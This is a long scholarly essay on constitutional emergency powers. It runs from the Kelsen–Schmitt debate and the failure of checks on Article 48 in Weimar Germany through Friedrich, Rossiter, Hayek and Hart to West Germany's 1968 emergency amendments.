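Parliament couldn't be the guardian either. On Schmitt's account, a nineteenth-century parliament could speak for the whole of society because it faced a king who controlled the state. By his own time, he argued, the parties had captured the state and were fighting over it on behalf of their supporters, and each called its own power legality and its opponents' criticism an attack on the constitution. Schmitt thought the president could represent the unity of the people and stand above the parties because the whole people elected him directly. He took the idea of this role from the French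 liberal Benjamin Constant, who had described the king in a constitutional monarchy as a "neutral power". The president was also always on duty, whereas judges have to meet and hear arguments, and rule only after the damage has been done.

### Judging one's own case

Kelsen reviewed the book the same year, and Vinx calls the review one of the most incisive criticisms ever made of Schmitt's constitutional theory. Kelsen starts from the old legal principle that nobody should be judge in his own case. A constitution has a guardian to keep those in power within its limits, so the worst choice for the job is someone whose acts the guardian would have to check.

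Kelsen thought Schmitt had made that choice and hidden it by describing parliament as the main threat to the constitution. But in the disputes of those years, lawyers were mostly asking whether the president and his government had gone beyond Article 48. A president who ruled on that question would be judging his own case. Kelsen could also point to experience, since the Austrian court's serious conflicts had been with the government, not parliament.

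Kelsen also doubted that an elected president could be neutral. A hereditary king might be, because he owes his position to no party, but a president has to win an election, usually with the backing of a party or coalition. Even then he represents at most a majority, and sometimes only the largest minority. Kelsen asked what would prevent the voters from choosing a loyal party man. He compared Schmitt's picture of a president who preserves unity and a parliament that destroys it to the Persian myth of Ormuzd and Ahriman, the good and evil spirits, "dressed up in a jurisprudential garb".

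Kelsen used Schmitt's own work against him on the nature of courts. In a 1912 book, Schmitt had shown that even an ordinary judgement contains an element of free decision. Górnisiewicz points out that Schmitt repeated this in *The Guardian of the Constitution* and inferred that the element must be larger in constitutional cases, but that is a difference of degree. Kelsen agreed that a constitutional judge has more room to choose than a criminal judge, and a legislator more than either. He denied that law stopped and politics began at any point on this scale. He added that if courts had to withdraw as soon as a rule's meaning became doubtful, they would be left with disputes about facts, although interpreting doubtful rules is the proper work of a judge.

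Kelsen seems to win this exchange. Schmitt's argument for keeping judges out of constitutional disputes required their work to be nearly mechanical, and he had spent twenty years showing that it wasn't. His worry still has some force, because a large enough difference of degree can matter. Deciding whether a country is safe leaves a judge far more discretion than deciding whether a debtor has paid, and Kelsen himself had warned about courts that read their own politics into vague words.

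The principle that no one should judge his own case concerns bias, and a biased judge can be correct. The president usually knows more about the danger than anyone else, but he can share what he knows by showing a court the reports he relies on. His better information is a reason to make him give evidence, but it doesn't follow that he should also decide the case.

According to Górnisiewicz, Kelsen supported Schmitt's efforts to strengthen the presidency politically, presumably in the hope of stopping the Nazis or a civil war. But he objected to presenting a political preference as the meaning of the constitution.

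### Who would end an emergency

If the president is the guardian of the constitution, then the person who uses the powers of Article 48 also judges whether the constitution is still in danger, as the sovereign does in *Political Theology*. There is an extra difficulty here, because the Reichstag had the right to end the emergency, but Schmitt regarded its parties as a cause of the danger. A president who believed him could treat a vote against his decrees as fresh evidence that the parties were tearing the state apart, and therefore as a reason to continue the emergency.

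On Kelsen's view, the president has power under Article 48 only while public safety and order are seriously disturbed or endangered, and he has no authority to keep his measures in force after that. A constitutional court could examine whether the condition still held and annul the decrees if it did not. The judges would use ordinary evidence, such as police reports and the testimony of officials. Kelsen held that a court should look at the facts as well as the law, and he criticised the High Court in 1932 for how it had judged the Reich's takeover of Prussia.

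The Reichstag could still end measures without giving reasons, and the court could also end those that had become unlawful. The president could dissolve the Reichstag but not the court, so the court could still end an emergency while parliament was dissolved. But someone would have to bring the case. The Austrian constitution of 1920 let the federal and regional governments challenge laws before its constitutional court, and copying that rule would leave people locked up by the police unable to bring a case themselves.

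Schmitt's complaint that courts act too late is strong at the start of an emergency. When rebels are marching on the capital, the government can't wait for a hearing. The complaint is weaker at the end. By the time people ask whether an emergency is over, the worst has usually passed, and the president's measures stay in place while the judges deliberate. If they take two months, some people will be detained for two more months without good reason. That is a serious harm, but the country will still have been defended during those months.

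Schmitt's claim that courts can only apply clear rules also weakens his argument here. Even if that is so, judges are well suited to enforcing a sunset clause, since they only need to compare two dates. Phrases such as "public safety and order" are harder to apply. Kelsen's advice to avoid vague words suggests that parliament should list what will count as the end of the danger, and the court should check whether those conditions have been met.

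The socialist jurist Hermann Heller rejected both Kelsen's and Schmitt's positions. He thought Kelsen had produced a theory of the state without a state, a "ghostly unreality". He agreed with Schmitt that a legal order needs somebody who can make a final and effective decision, in an emergency even against the letter of the law. But he reversed Schmitt's definition of the sovereign. For Heller, the sovereign is whoever decides about the *normal* situation in accordance with the constitution, and only someone in that position can lawfully decide about the exceptional one. In a democracy, he located sovereignty in the state's organisation as a whole, not in a single office. Dyzenhaus shows that, on this account, the president's powers under Article 48 were conditional on parliament's power to confirm or strike down his measures and on the voters' power to decide by plebiscite. The president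 could break an ordinary rule to save the legal order, but he could not free himself from parliament and the voters, who could end his measures. Heller's account is probably the most realistic of the three about what officials do in a crisis. It is vaguer than Kelsen's about what happens when the president, parliament and voters disagree, because it makes them jointly sovereign without ranking them.

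### Who guards the court?

A critic of Kelsen can ask who will check the judges. If a president needs a court above him because he might abuse his power, the judges might abuse theirs and need someone above them, and so on without end. Hobbes used this regress in *Leviathan*, arguing that anyone who puts the sovereign under the civil law must also appoint a judge to punish him, and that judge becomes the new sovereign. He concluded that the series has to end with someone whom the civil law doesn't bind.

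A legalist, someone who holds that law can create, limit and end emergency powers, can answer that the regress applies to every guardian, including the president, so it gives no reason to prefer him to a court. The legalist can add that the principle that no one should judge their own case is a reason against choosing the president.

A body with the last word can also have very little power. Kelsen called a constitutional court a "negative legislator" because it can strike down a law but can't issue orders of its own. If the judges fail to end an emergency that is over, the country is no worse off than it would have been without a court. If they end one too soon, the army may lose powers it badly needs, which is a real drawback of Kelsen's scheme. A drafter could reduce this risk by delaying the effect of such rulings for a few weeks, so that parliament has time to pass a new law. There is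 no comparable way to correct a president who wrongly keeps his powers.

The regress also assumes a hierarchy in which each guardian has another above it. Kelsen wanted to distribute power among several bodies so that they could control one another. Under an arrangement like his, the court can annul the president's decrees, parliament elects some of the judges, and the voters elect parliament. Each has the final say on only some matters.

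None of these answers explains why a president with an army should obey the judges. In The New Rambler's *Guarding the Guardians*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer suggests that Kelsen too easily assumed that court rulings would enforce themselves because people are used to obeying the law. Schauer's example is President Eisenhower, who sent troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, to enforce Supreme Court decisions on school segregation, although he thought the decisions premature or mistaken. Schauer takes this as a point in favour of Schmitt's strong executive. It also counts against Schmitt, since Eisenhower commanded the troops but let the judges decide what to use them for. The problem was worse in Weimar, where the president would have had to enforce a ruling against himself because, as Vinx notes, the constitution gave him the task of executing the High Court's judgements.

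Kelsen's theory can describe a president who defies a ruling that his emergency is over, but it can't stop him. In 1927 Kelsen acknowledged that anyone who looks behind positive law, the law that people have actually made, finds the "Gorgon head of power". He later held that a legal order must be effective in its territory to be a state. If the police, the army and the public went along with the president for good, a follower of Kelsen would eventually have to say that a new legal order had replaced the old one. Schmitt would see this as proof that the president had been sovereign from the beginning. A legalist can reply that the president broke the law on a particular day, and that every official had a legal reason to refuse him until the new order replaced the old. Whether officials act on such a reason depends on their habits and courage, which no constitution can guarantee.

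Governments can also remove a guardian without disobeying him. Kelsen lost his seat on the Austrian court after a constitutional reform in 1929. Neumann's *Hans Kelsen* (2012) describes him as outraged by political interference with the judges' independence and hurt by antisemitic abuse. He left Austria in 1930 for a chair at Cologne, a year before he published his reply to Schmitt.

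## How the checks on emergency rule failed in Germany, 1930 to 1934

By 1930, emergency decrees were nothing new in Germany. Morsey (1992), in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, counts 136 from 1919 to 1923. Dyzenhaus (1997), in *Legal Theory in the Collapse of Weimar*, points out that President Ebert used Article 48 against rebellions, but more often for economic, fiscal and social problems. The Reichstag required him to cancel a decree only once. Where he could, Ebert preferred to ask the deputies for an enabling statute, which allowed decrees on a particular issue for a limited time and left the Reichstag a veto.

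Some of these measures long outlived the crises that prompted them. The index to the Reichstag's minutes for 1928 to 1930, Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Ausnahmezustand*, shows that a decree of March 1921 on special courts stayed on the books until August 1928. A decree of August 1923 on the surrender of foreign assets lasted until March 1931, according to the next volume, Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Ausnahmezustand und Notverordnungen*. The measures stayed in force because nobody got round to ending them, and nobody had to argue that the crises of 1921 and 1923 were still going on.

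### The repeal of July 1930

In March 1930 President Hindenburg made Heinrich Brüning, of the Catholic Centre Party, chancellor of a government without a majority. On 16 July the Reichstag rejected Brüning's plan to cover the budget deficit, which included tax increases, by 256 votes to about 200. Hindenburg put a modified version into force by decree under Article 48. The Social Democrats moved to repeal the decree, and on 18 July the Reichstag did so by 236 to 221, according to Weimarer Republik's *July 1930*.

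The deputies knew that the Reichstag might be dissolved if they repealed the decrees. On the evening of 16 July, a German newspaper had reported, under the headline *Besondere Vollmachten für den Reichskanzler* (1930) ("Special Powers for the Chancellor"), that Hindenburg had already authorised Brüning to dissolve it in that case. Brüning did so on the day of the repeal.

The government did not openly defy the vote. The Reich Chancellery's files, as catalogued by Archivportal-D, include papers on withdrawing the decrees of 16 July. But on 26 July, eight days after the vote, Hindenburg issued a new decree with a modified version of the same programme. Nothing in Article 48 stopped the president from reissuing a measure that the Reichstag had ended, and this time no Reichstag was sitting to repeal it.

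It was also doubtful that there had been an emergency under Article 48. Time's report that month, *Hindenburg into Dictator*, asked whether "mere Socialist obstruction of the Budget" could endanger public security in a country at peace. *Passersby Read Election Posters for Various Parties Campaigning for the Reichstag Election*, from German History in Documents and Images, calls the first decree unconstitutional because it enacted a bill that the Reichstag had just rejected. Government lawyers could answer that the Depression was a danger to public order, and the title of the second decree referred to financial, economic and social emergencies. Nobody with the power to settle the question considered it before the election.

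### Why the deputies stopped voting for repeal

The election of 14 September 1930 raised the Nazis from 12 seats to 107, which German History in Documents and Images calls their breakthrough. The extreme parties now held so many seats that no government could find a working majority. The Social Democrats, still the largest party, decided to tolerate Brüning (Weimarer Republik, *September 1930*). In October the Reichstag set aside every motion of no confidence in his government by 317 votes to 234 (Bayerische Staatsbibliothek).

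On 1 December Hindenburg signed a large package of austerity measures. Communists, Nazis and German Nationalists all moved to repeal it. The Social Democrats voted against repeal because it could have brought another dissolution, according to Weimarer Republik's *December 1930*. These were some of the main roll-call votes:

| Date | What the motion would have repealed | For repeal | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
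| 18 July 1930 | Budget decree of 16 July | 236 | 221 |
| 6 December 1930 | Financial decree of 1 December | 254 | 292 |
| October 1931 | All decrees since 10 February 1931 | 233 | 335 |
| October 1931 | Financial and political decree of 6 October | 246 | 302 |
| 12 September 1932 | Economic decree of 4 September | 512 | 42 |

Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag both times a majority voted to repeal emergency decrees. The votes in between are therefore weak evidence of whether the deputies thought an emergency still existed, because many of them were deciding whether to risk another election while the Nazis were gaining support.

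The right of repeal gave the Social Democrats some influence over the content of the decrees even while the deputies weren't using it. Brüning needed the party to keep voting against repeal, and the December package contained concessions it had negotiated, such as exempting unemployed people from health insurance contributions. The party had no such influence over whether government by decree would end.

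The number of decrees grew quickly. The Reichstag's index lists three from the dissolution to the end of 1930, 42 in 1931, and 36 more by 4 September 1932. A few of these only withdrew earlier decrees. Over the same period the Reichstag's ordinary work shrank, from 94 sittings in 1930 to 13 in 1932. Some decrees dealt with an obvious crisis, such as those that closed the banks for several days in July 1931. Others dealt with customs duties, the showing of foreign films, and fertiliser for the spring planting. In March 1932 the president set the rules for the Reich's revenue and spending for the next three months. Once emergency power became the usual way to pass a budget, it was hard to say what event would end the emergency. Order on the streets would not have been enough, because the government also needed a majority in the Reichstag.

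### The takeover of Prussia

Hindenburg dismissed Brüning at the end of May 1932 and appointed Franz von Papen, an ultra-conservative who wanted to stop depending on the Social Democrats. According to Vinx, Papen looked to the Nazis for support instead. The government dissolved the Reichstag again. In June it lifted the ban on the SA, the Nazi paramilitary force, left the ban on its communist counterpart in place, and then forbade the states to ban Nazi organisations. Street fighting followed that killed 99 people and wounded more than 1,000.

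Prussia contained almost two-thirds of Germany's population. Its government, a coalition dominated by Social Democrats, had lost its majority in April but stayed on as a caretaker because no majority could agree on a successor. On 14 July President Hindenburg gave Papen a decree for taking over the state, which Papen held until he had an occasion to use it. On 17 July a battle in Altona, then a Prussian town next to Hamburg, left 17 dead. On 20 July Papen made himself commissioner for Prussia and removed its ministers. Hindenburg had therefore found that Prussia was in a state of emergency three days before the battle that gave Papen his pretext, although there had already been weeks of fighting.

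On 20 July Hindenburg issued a separate decree to restore order in Berlin and the surrounding province of Brandenburg. He withdrew it by the end of the month, but the decree for the whole of Prussia stayed in force. So the president could decide that the capital no longer needed special measures to keep order and still keep the Prussian ministers, who had governed from there, out of office.

The Prussian government considered armed resistance but expected to lose, and its Social Democratic members were committed to legal methods, so it went to the High Court. On 25 July the judges refused to stop Papen from taking office in the meantime, because an injunction would anticipate their final decision. They gave that decision on 25 October, 97 days after the takeover.

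While the case was pending, a newly elected Reichstag could have ended the takeover. The Social Democrats introduced a motion to repeal the Prussia decree, but on 12 September, before it came up, the Communists called for an immediate vote to repeal the economic decree of 4 September. According to Weimarer Republik, Papen belatedly put an order dissolving the Reichstag on the desk of its president, the Nazi Hermann Göring. Göring let the vote go ahead, and Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Ausnahmezustand* for 1932 gives the result as 512 to 42. The government maintained that the Reichstag had ceased to exist before the count finished. Its view prevailed, and that Reichstag never voted on the Prussia decree.

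### The case before the High Court

Schmitt was one of the Reich's lawyers. The Prussian side quoted his new book, *Legality and Legitimacy*, against him. In it he had called it suicidal for a parliamentary democracy to give an equal chance of power to a party that wanted to destroy it. Prussia's lawyer, Arnold Brecht, took this as support for keeping the Nazis out of power. Schmitt replied that the real issue was who should decide which party was an enemy of the state. He argued that one side in the conflict would decide in its own interest, so an independent government had to do it.

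This is Kelsen's principle that nobody should judge his own case, but Schmitt applied it only to Prussia. Hermann Heller, who represented the Prussian parliament's Social Democrats in court, pointed out that the Reich government had no majority in the Reichstag either. He also argued that Papen had arranged the takeover with the Nazis, which would make Papen as much a party to the conflict as the Prussian ministers.

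Schmitt argued that the court could guard the constitution only in legal matters, and that this dispute was political and therefore belonged to the president. He added that the Prussian ministers had no right to appear, because the commissioner had lawfully replaced them. As Dyzenhaus notes, this argument assumes the replacement was lawful, which the court had yet to decide.

The judges did not go as far as Schmitt wanted. They rejected Papen's accusation that Prussia had neglected its duties to the Reich, which would have justified intervention under the first paragraph of Article 48. On the second paragraph, which covered threats to public safety and order, they avoided ruling on whether they had the power to review the existence of an emergency. They said they did not need to, because Germany had obviously been on the verge of civil war. In their view, it made no difference whether the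 Reich government had helped cause the situation. They considered the alleged deal with the Nazis unproved, and thought that even if there had been one, the president might still have been trying to restore order. They left it to him to judge how much he needed to take over in Prussia.

The judges set one limit by ruling that the Reich could not permanently depose the Prussian ministers, who kept the right to represent Prussia in the Reichsrat (the chamber of the states) and before their own parliament. Papen kept control of the police and the rest of the administration. The takeover was supposed to be temporary, but the judges left the president to decide when it would end.

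The judges could have examined the danger more closely. When the court's president asked Heller whether he denied that there was disorder in Prussia, Heller answered that Germany had not had public safety and order since 1914. He wanted the judges to ask whether the disorder was serious enough to justify this intervention, and whether the Prussian government was willing and able to deal with it. Without such a threshold, a Reich president can always point to unrest somewhere and never has to end an emergency.

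### Kelsen's criticism of the judgment

Kelsen published a detailed critique before the official text of the judgment came out. He thought the judges were right to claim the power to examine whether the conditions of Article 48 existed, but he found their reasoning contradictory because they had no principled reason to uphold some limits on the president and not others. He also doubted that ministers without an administration could use the rights the judges had left them.

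Kelsen also criticised the form of the ruling. The judges had declared the decree invalid only "insofar as" it infringed those rights, without specifying which parts were invalid. The president had to carry out the court's judgments, so he would have had to work out what this one required. Kelsen concluded that it did not oblige him to do anything.

At the end of his critique, Kelsen blamed the constitution more than the judges, because it provided no proper constitutional court and the Reichstag had never passed the statute that Article 48 called for. Without that statute, he wrote, Article 48 could legally be read either broadly or narrowly. Dyzenhaus objects that this leaves Kelsen with no legal reason to say that the court should have decided otherwise.

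The objection is fair and exposes a gap in Kelsen's case for courts. If the law does not define an emergency, then by Kelsen's theory a judge who defers to the president applies it as correctly as one who overrules him. Kelsen's court would therefore need parliament to list the conditions for an emergency. Heller thought judges could do without such a list. He argued that emergency powers exist to restore the normal constitutional situation, here parliamentary democracy, so using them to abolish it is unlawful. That argument would have given the High Court a reason to rule against Papen.

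### The decree of 28 February 1933

By January 1933 Papen's successor, General Kurt von Schleicher, wanted to dissolve the Reichstag and govern for a prolonged period without an elected parliament. Hindenburg refused. On 30 January he appointed Hitler instead, hoping that Hitler would find a majority. Göring took over as commissioner for Prussia, so the Nazis acquired the police of Germany's largest state through a measure that the High Court had approved as temporary.

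On 27 February a fire destroyed much of the Reichstag building. The next day Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended, until further notice, all seven of the rights listed in Article 48. With a national election five days away, the police could now arrest and hold political opponents without a judge's approval. The decree stayed in force until 1945. Morsey calls it the real basic law of the Third Reich and says it established a permanent state of exception.

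In principle the Reichstag could still demand repeal. Instead, on 23 March, it passed the Enabling Act by a two-thirds majority and gave Hitler's government the legal cover it wanted. Goebbels wrote in his diary the next day that the Nazis were now masters of the Reich under the constitution too.

In August 1934, Schmitt defended that June's purge in "The Führer Protects the Law", arguing that Hitler had acted as the nation's supreme judge. Two years earlier, Schmitt had told the High Court that legal matters belonged to judges. Under his new argument, Hitler, who had decided that there was a danger and ordered people shot because of it, also judged whether his own actions were lawful.

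Scholars disagree about whether the article follows from Schmitt's earlier theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some attribute his conduct after 1933 to ambition, while others, including Dyzenhaus, think his hostility to liberal law disposed him to support the regime. He may well have been an opportunist, but his 1922 theory gave him no grounds for objecting to the killings, since under it only the sovereign could decide whether an exception existed.

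### Two lessons from Weimar

The checks on emergency rule failed for particular reasons, which drafters can do something about, as West German legislators later tried to do. The Reichstag ended the decree in July 1930, but the government used a separate power to dissolve the Reichstag and then reissued the measure. In 1932 the judges had jurisdiction but chose to defer. These cases do not show that courts and parliaments are unable to restrain an emergency government, although some people draw that lesson, and Dyzenhaus admits that the 1932 judgment seemed to bear out Schmitt's view that legal limits are in substance no limits at all.

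A braver judgment might have made a difference. Dyzenhaus concedes that by October it might have had little direct effect, but he argues that Papen, Schleicher and Hindenburg were anxious to appear to keep within the law and that a defeat would have damaged them. Historians disagree about whether courts and other institutions could still have changed the course of events at that point.

The pessimists are right about parliaments whose members don't want the constitution to survive. The 512 deputies who voted against Papen's decree in September 1932 included both Nazis and Communists. If Papen had been unable to dissolve the Reichstag, it would have ended his measures, but it could not have agreed on a democratic government to replace him. Six months later two-thirds of the deputies present voted for Hitler's Enabling Act, although by then the police were arresting his opponents.

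Others conclude that the checks failed because nobody could review the president's decisions. Brecht, looking back in 1944, thought the trouble with Article 48 was less the breadth of the powers than that they could be used without control. This explains how Hindenburg could dissolve the Reichstag, reissue a repealed decree and hand Prussia to Papen, but not why the crisis came when it did. Ebert had the same powers, issued far more decrees than Hindenburg did before 1930, and used them to preserve parliamentary government. The last government with a majority fell in March 1930, four months before Hindenburg overrode the Reichstag, because its parties could not agree on unemployment benefits.

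The lack of review made little difference while the president wanted the emergency to end. It became decisive under Paul von Hindenburg, whose advisers wanted to govern without parliament. In February 1933 he signed the Reichstag Fire Decree, which gave Hitler's government emergency powers with no end date.

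## Rules that give the ending to someone else, 1937 to 1979

The collapse of the Weimar Republic led several legalists to look for rules that might have saved it. One was Carl Friedrich, a German-born political scientist at Harvard. At about the time Hitler came to power, he had predicted in an article that Germany would remain a constitutional, democratic state. In the preface to *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937), he admitted that the Nazis made him "look like a fool". In the same book he argued that whoever uses emergency powers must not also decide when they end. Other legalists took up this idea over the next four decades, and West Germany wrote a version of it into its constitution in 1968.

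### Friedrich's four conditions

Friedrich used the term "constitutional dictatorship" for any temporary concentration of power to meet an emergency. His model was Rome, where the dictatorship protected the republic for several centuries without producing a usurper. He thought this was due to four conditions:

- the appointment of the dictator followed precise constitutional forms;
- the dictator could not declare the emergency himself;
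- he used his powers to defend the existing constitution, never to change it;
- he had a strict time limit of six months at most.

Some historians now doubt that Rome kept strictly to the six months, which weakens the explanation, though the conditions may still be sensible ones.

Friedrich rejected Schmitt's view that emergency powers were akin to those of early modern kings' commissars. A king sent out commissars while he was gathering power, and when they became permanent they formed the core of his bureaucracy, but a constitutional dictatorship that becomes permanent destroys the constitution. Friedrich also noted that a king can recall a commissar far more easily than a large assembly can, especially when the commissar commands the forces fighting a real emergency, so a republic needs more than a right of recall.

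Friedrich then tested modern constitutions and found that they did badly. The British and French parliaments and the US Congress formally gave emergency powers to someone other than themselves, but a prime minister, or a president with a solid majority, led the legislature that granted him those powers. Friedrich therefore considered such leaders "really self-appointed". The same objection applied to parliament's right to end the emergency, because the government could usually count on its majority not to use that right.

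Friedrich suspected that Franklin Roosevelt would have been less sure the country needed a temporary dictator if asking Congress to appoint one had meant giving up his own presidential powers. If Roosevelt had then been responsible for declaring the crisis over, and had regained his powers by doing so, it might have ended sooner. Friedrich imagined an arrangement in which the person who ended the emergency would gain power by doing so, rather than lose it as under most emergency laws.

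Friedrich wrote that the dictator must have no discretion over "declaring or calling off" the emergency. This goes further than his argument requires. Powers that last until their holder agrees to end them threaten the constitution, but a dictator who resigns early, as Roman custom obliged him to, does not.

Friedrich saw, as Schmitt had, that people disagree about what counts as a return to normal. Soldiers can usually tell when they have won a battle, but in an economic crisis one party may believe that social peace requires destroying the trade unions, while another believes that it requires seizing private industry. Schmitt inferred that somebody has to decide when the crisis is over. Friedrich thought the vagueness of such crises made a fixed end date all the more important, and he found it curious that no modern constitution had insisted on one.

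In *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), the US Supreme Court held that martial law has no place where the ordinary courts are open and working. This gave American judges a nearly observable test, since they could see whether a court was sitting without relying on the president's intelligence reports. But the Court ruled a year after the Civil War had ended, and the test fits invasions and rebellions better than financial crises, during which the courts usually stay open. German judges had no such test because, according to Friedrich, the continental tradition did not let a court inquire into facts that the government alleged.

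Friedrich concluded that nobody can undo a temporary concentration of powers unless "residuary power is left somewhere for that purpose", meaning that some body must keep enough authority throughout the emergency to end it. He did not think legal rules would be enough, and compared them to a brake that may help to bring a skidding constitution back on course. Much would depend on the army, which in Germany had refused to march against Hitler. Friedrich wanted soldiers to be loyal to the constitution, not just neutral. After the war he kept all four conditions in a revised edition, *Constitutional Government and Democracy*, and still found that modern constitutions did not meet them.

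### Rossiter's criteria

Clinton Rossiter, an American political scientist, compared emergency government in Rome, Weimar Germany, France, Britain and the United States in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948). He believed that democracies need emergency powers in a crisis, but he warned of their dangers. A blog post, *Is America at Risk of "Constitutional Dictatorship"?* (2018), reproduces his warnings at length. The most obvious danger was that a constitutional dictatorship might "abandon its qualifying adjective" and become permanent. Rossiter also worried that people with no wish to overthrow the constitution might use emergency institutions to block every legal and electoral attempt to remove them. Papen's government in 1932 comes close to that description.

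Rossiter ended the book with eleven criteria for emergency government, and about half of them concern its ending. Emergency government should not begin without specific provision for its end. One criterion bars the people who hold the powers from deciding to start the emergency, and another bars them from deciding to end it. The powers must not outlast the crisis. No measure should be permanent in character or effect, and afterwards the country should return as completely as possible to its previous conditions.

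Unlike Friedrich's conditions, the last two require the removal of emergency measures as well as emergency powers. Rossiter wanted this because measures can continue after an emergency ends, as some German decrees of the early 1920s did. He did not expect complete success. He wrote that no constitutional government had ever used emergency powers without some permanent change, and that the change had always made the state stronger.

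Rossiter's criteria are less strict about time than Friedrich's. Friedrich wanted a fixed date, whereas Rossiter required the powers to end with the crisis, which means somebody must judge when it is over. He barred the holder of the powers from making that judgment, but his wording would still allow an assembly that follows the holder's lead to make it.

### Hayek's split

The economist and political philosopher Friedrich Hayek answered Schmitt's definition of the sovereign in 1979, in the third volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty*. Mises Institute's *Hayek Explains Emergency Powers* reprints the passage. Hayek opposed government by command, but he accepted that war, rebellion or natural disaster may force a free society to give somebody powers that nobody normally has. He also accepted that anyone who holds such powers can easily prolong the emergency.

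He found "some plausibility" in the claim that whoever can proclaim an emergency, and suspend parts of the constitution because of it, is the true sovereign. But it would be true only if a body could give itself the powers by proclaiming the emergency. Hayek saw no need for that, and proposed a different procedure:

1. A standing committee of the legislative assembly can grant the government limited emergency powers at short notice.
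2. The full assembly meets and decides how far the powers go and how long they last.
3. By declaring the emergency, the assembly gives up the powers it normally has, and keeps only the right to revoke what it has granted.
4. After the emergency, it confirms or cancels the government's measures and provides compensation for people who had to submit to them.

This arrangement turns Friedrich's remark about Roosevelt into an institution. The assembly loses some of its ordinary powers when it declares an emergency and regains them when it ends one. The government, which gains power from the emergency, cannot start or prolong it.

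Hayek's rules also challenge the right part of Schmitt's argument, because under them no one decides both whether there is an emergency and what to do about it.

The split would achieve little if the government controlled the assembly, so Hayek wanted the assembly to be separate from the chamber that supports the government. Each age group would vote once, at about age 45, to elect some of its own members for a single fifteen-year term. These members would not depend on a party for re-election, so a government would have little influence over them. No country has adopted this plan, so nobody knows whether it would work. The Mises Institute's commentary adds that two separate bodies will not check each other if the same elite runs both, and that only groups with opposed interests are likely to do so.

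The same commentary describes how far American states were from Hayek's scheme during the Covid-19 pandemic. A governor could declare an emergency alone, and the governor's own officials then used the powers. In most states both houses of the legislature had to pass a resolution to end the emergency, and in some the legislature could meet out of session only if the governor called it.

The Supreme Court of the Philippines divided the decisions differently in *David v. Macapagal-Arroyo* (2006). It held that the president could declare a national emergency alone, but could not take over private utilities unless Congress passed a law to allow it. She also could not decide when the circumstances that justified a takeover had ended. The ruling shows that judges can separate a declaration from the powers a president hopes to get by it, but also that much can happen under a declaration alone. Police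 had already arrested Randolf David, one of the petitioners, on his way to a rally and held him for seven hours. They had also searched a newspaper's offices without a warrant at one in the morning. The court later found both actions illegal.

### Hart's scorer

Hayek's assembly has the last word on whether the emergency continues, but it does not therefore decide what is true, as a follower of Schmitt could claim. H. L. A. Hart had already explained why in the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He imagined a game that people at first play without an official, keeping score themselves by applying the scoring rule and mostly agreeing. Then they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. A player can still say that the ball crossed the line, but that statement no longer determines the score.

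The scoring rule still binds a scorer whose rulings are final. He has a duty to apply it as well as he can, and he can get it wrong, although his wrong rulings count. Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says it is, so the scorer can't make a mistake.

Suppose a statute gives a governor special powers for as long as floodwater cuts off any town by road, and makes his certificate conclusive as to when that ends. The last road reopens in March, but he doesn't sign the certificate until June. His orders in April and May are valid, and the police may enforce them. But from March onwards he was breaking his duty to end the emergency, and the engineer who inspected the road could truthfully say that it was over. Schmitt's sovereign, like the scorer in a game of "scorer's discretion", has no rule to apply.

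Criticism of a governor's refusal to end an emergency can change the result even if nobody can overturn the refusal, because the question comes up again every day. A scorer rules on a goal once, but a governor who wrongly refused to end an emergency on Monday has the same duty to end it on Tuesday.

Hart also recognised that a game survives some plainly wrong rulings, but if the scorer regularly ignores the rule and the players go along with him, they are playing a different game. The same can happen with emergencies. In Egypt, where governments renewed the state of emergency for decades, the legal condition can't have had much influence on the later renewals. Schmitt's theory describes such a country quite well, but it doesn't follow that it describes every country where someone makes the final decision.

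Hart's distinction also needs a rule specific enough to apply. An engineer can say whether a road is open, but if the statute referred only to "public safety and order", many of the governor's rulings would be neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. Even an honest governor would then be close to playing scorer's discretion.

### The West German amendments of 1968

West Germany's constitution of 1949, the Basic Law, contained little about emergencies, partly because of how Weimar presidents had used Article 48. The three Western Allies had kept the right to act if their troops there were in danger. On 30 May 1968, after years of dispute and large protests, the Bundestag, the federal parliament, passed emergency amendments by 384 votes to 100. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, publishes an official English translation of the amended Basic Law.

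The main amendments concern a "state of defence", when the country is under armed attack or faces an imminent one. The government must apply for it, the Bundestag must declare it by two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of all its members, and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, must consent. Command of the armed forces then passes from the defence minister to the chancellor.

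If the Bundestag can't meet in time, a Joint Committee of members from both chambers takes its place. *German Constitutional Law and Doctrine on State of Emergency* (2006) notes that this committee also exists in ordinary times, so nobody has to set it up during an emergency. It can pass laws but can't amend or suspend the constitution. If an attack has begun and no authority is able to act, the state of defence counts as declared from the moment the attack started. The drafters thus provided for a case in which nobody decides on the exception.

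The Bundestag can end the state of defence at any time, with the Bundesrat's consent. The article requires no special majority, and the Bundesrat can force the Bundestag to take a decision. Neither the chancellor nor the federal president has a veto, and the president only promulgates the result. The article also contains a scoring rule in Hart's sense, a standard by which the chambers' decision can be wrong even though it is final. In the translation that WIPO publishes, they must end the state of defence "without delay" once the grounds for declaring it have gone.

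Many of these provisions correspond to something that went wrong between 1919 and 1933:

| What happened under the Weimar constitution | Provision in the Basic Law |
|---|---|
| The president found on his own authority that there was an emergency | Two-thirds of the Bundestag and the consent of the Bundesrat (Art. 115a) |
| Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag when it repealed his decree in July 1930 | No dissolution during a state of defence (Art. 115h) |
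| He reissued the decree eight days after the repeal | A new state of defence needs two-thirds again (Art. 115a) |
| Decrees outlived their crises by years | The Joint Committee's laws lapse six months after the end at the latest (Art. 115k) |
| No court clearly had the power to review the president's emergency measures | Nobody may impair the Constitutional Court's work (Art. 115g) |
| Police held opponents indefinitely without a judge | At most four days where no judge has been able to act (Art. 115c) |

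Other, shorter articles cover unrest at home, and they also let someone else end the emergency. If a state can't or won't deal with a danger to the constitutional order, the federal government may take command of the state's police, much as Papen did in Prussia. It must give up command when the danger is removed, or at any time if the Bundesrat demands it. In 1932 the other German states could only join Prussia's lawsuit, but today their governments could end such a takeover by a vote in the Bundesrat. If the federal government uses soldiers against armed insurgents, either chamber of parliament can stop it.

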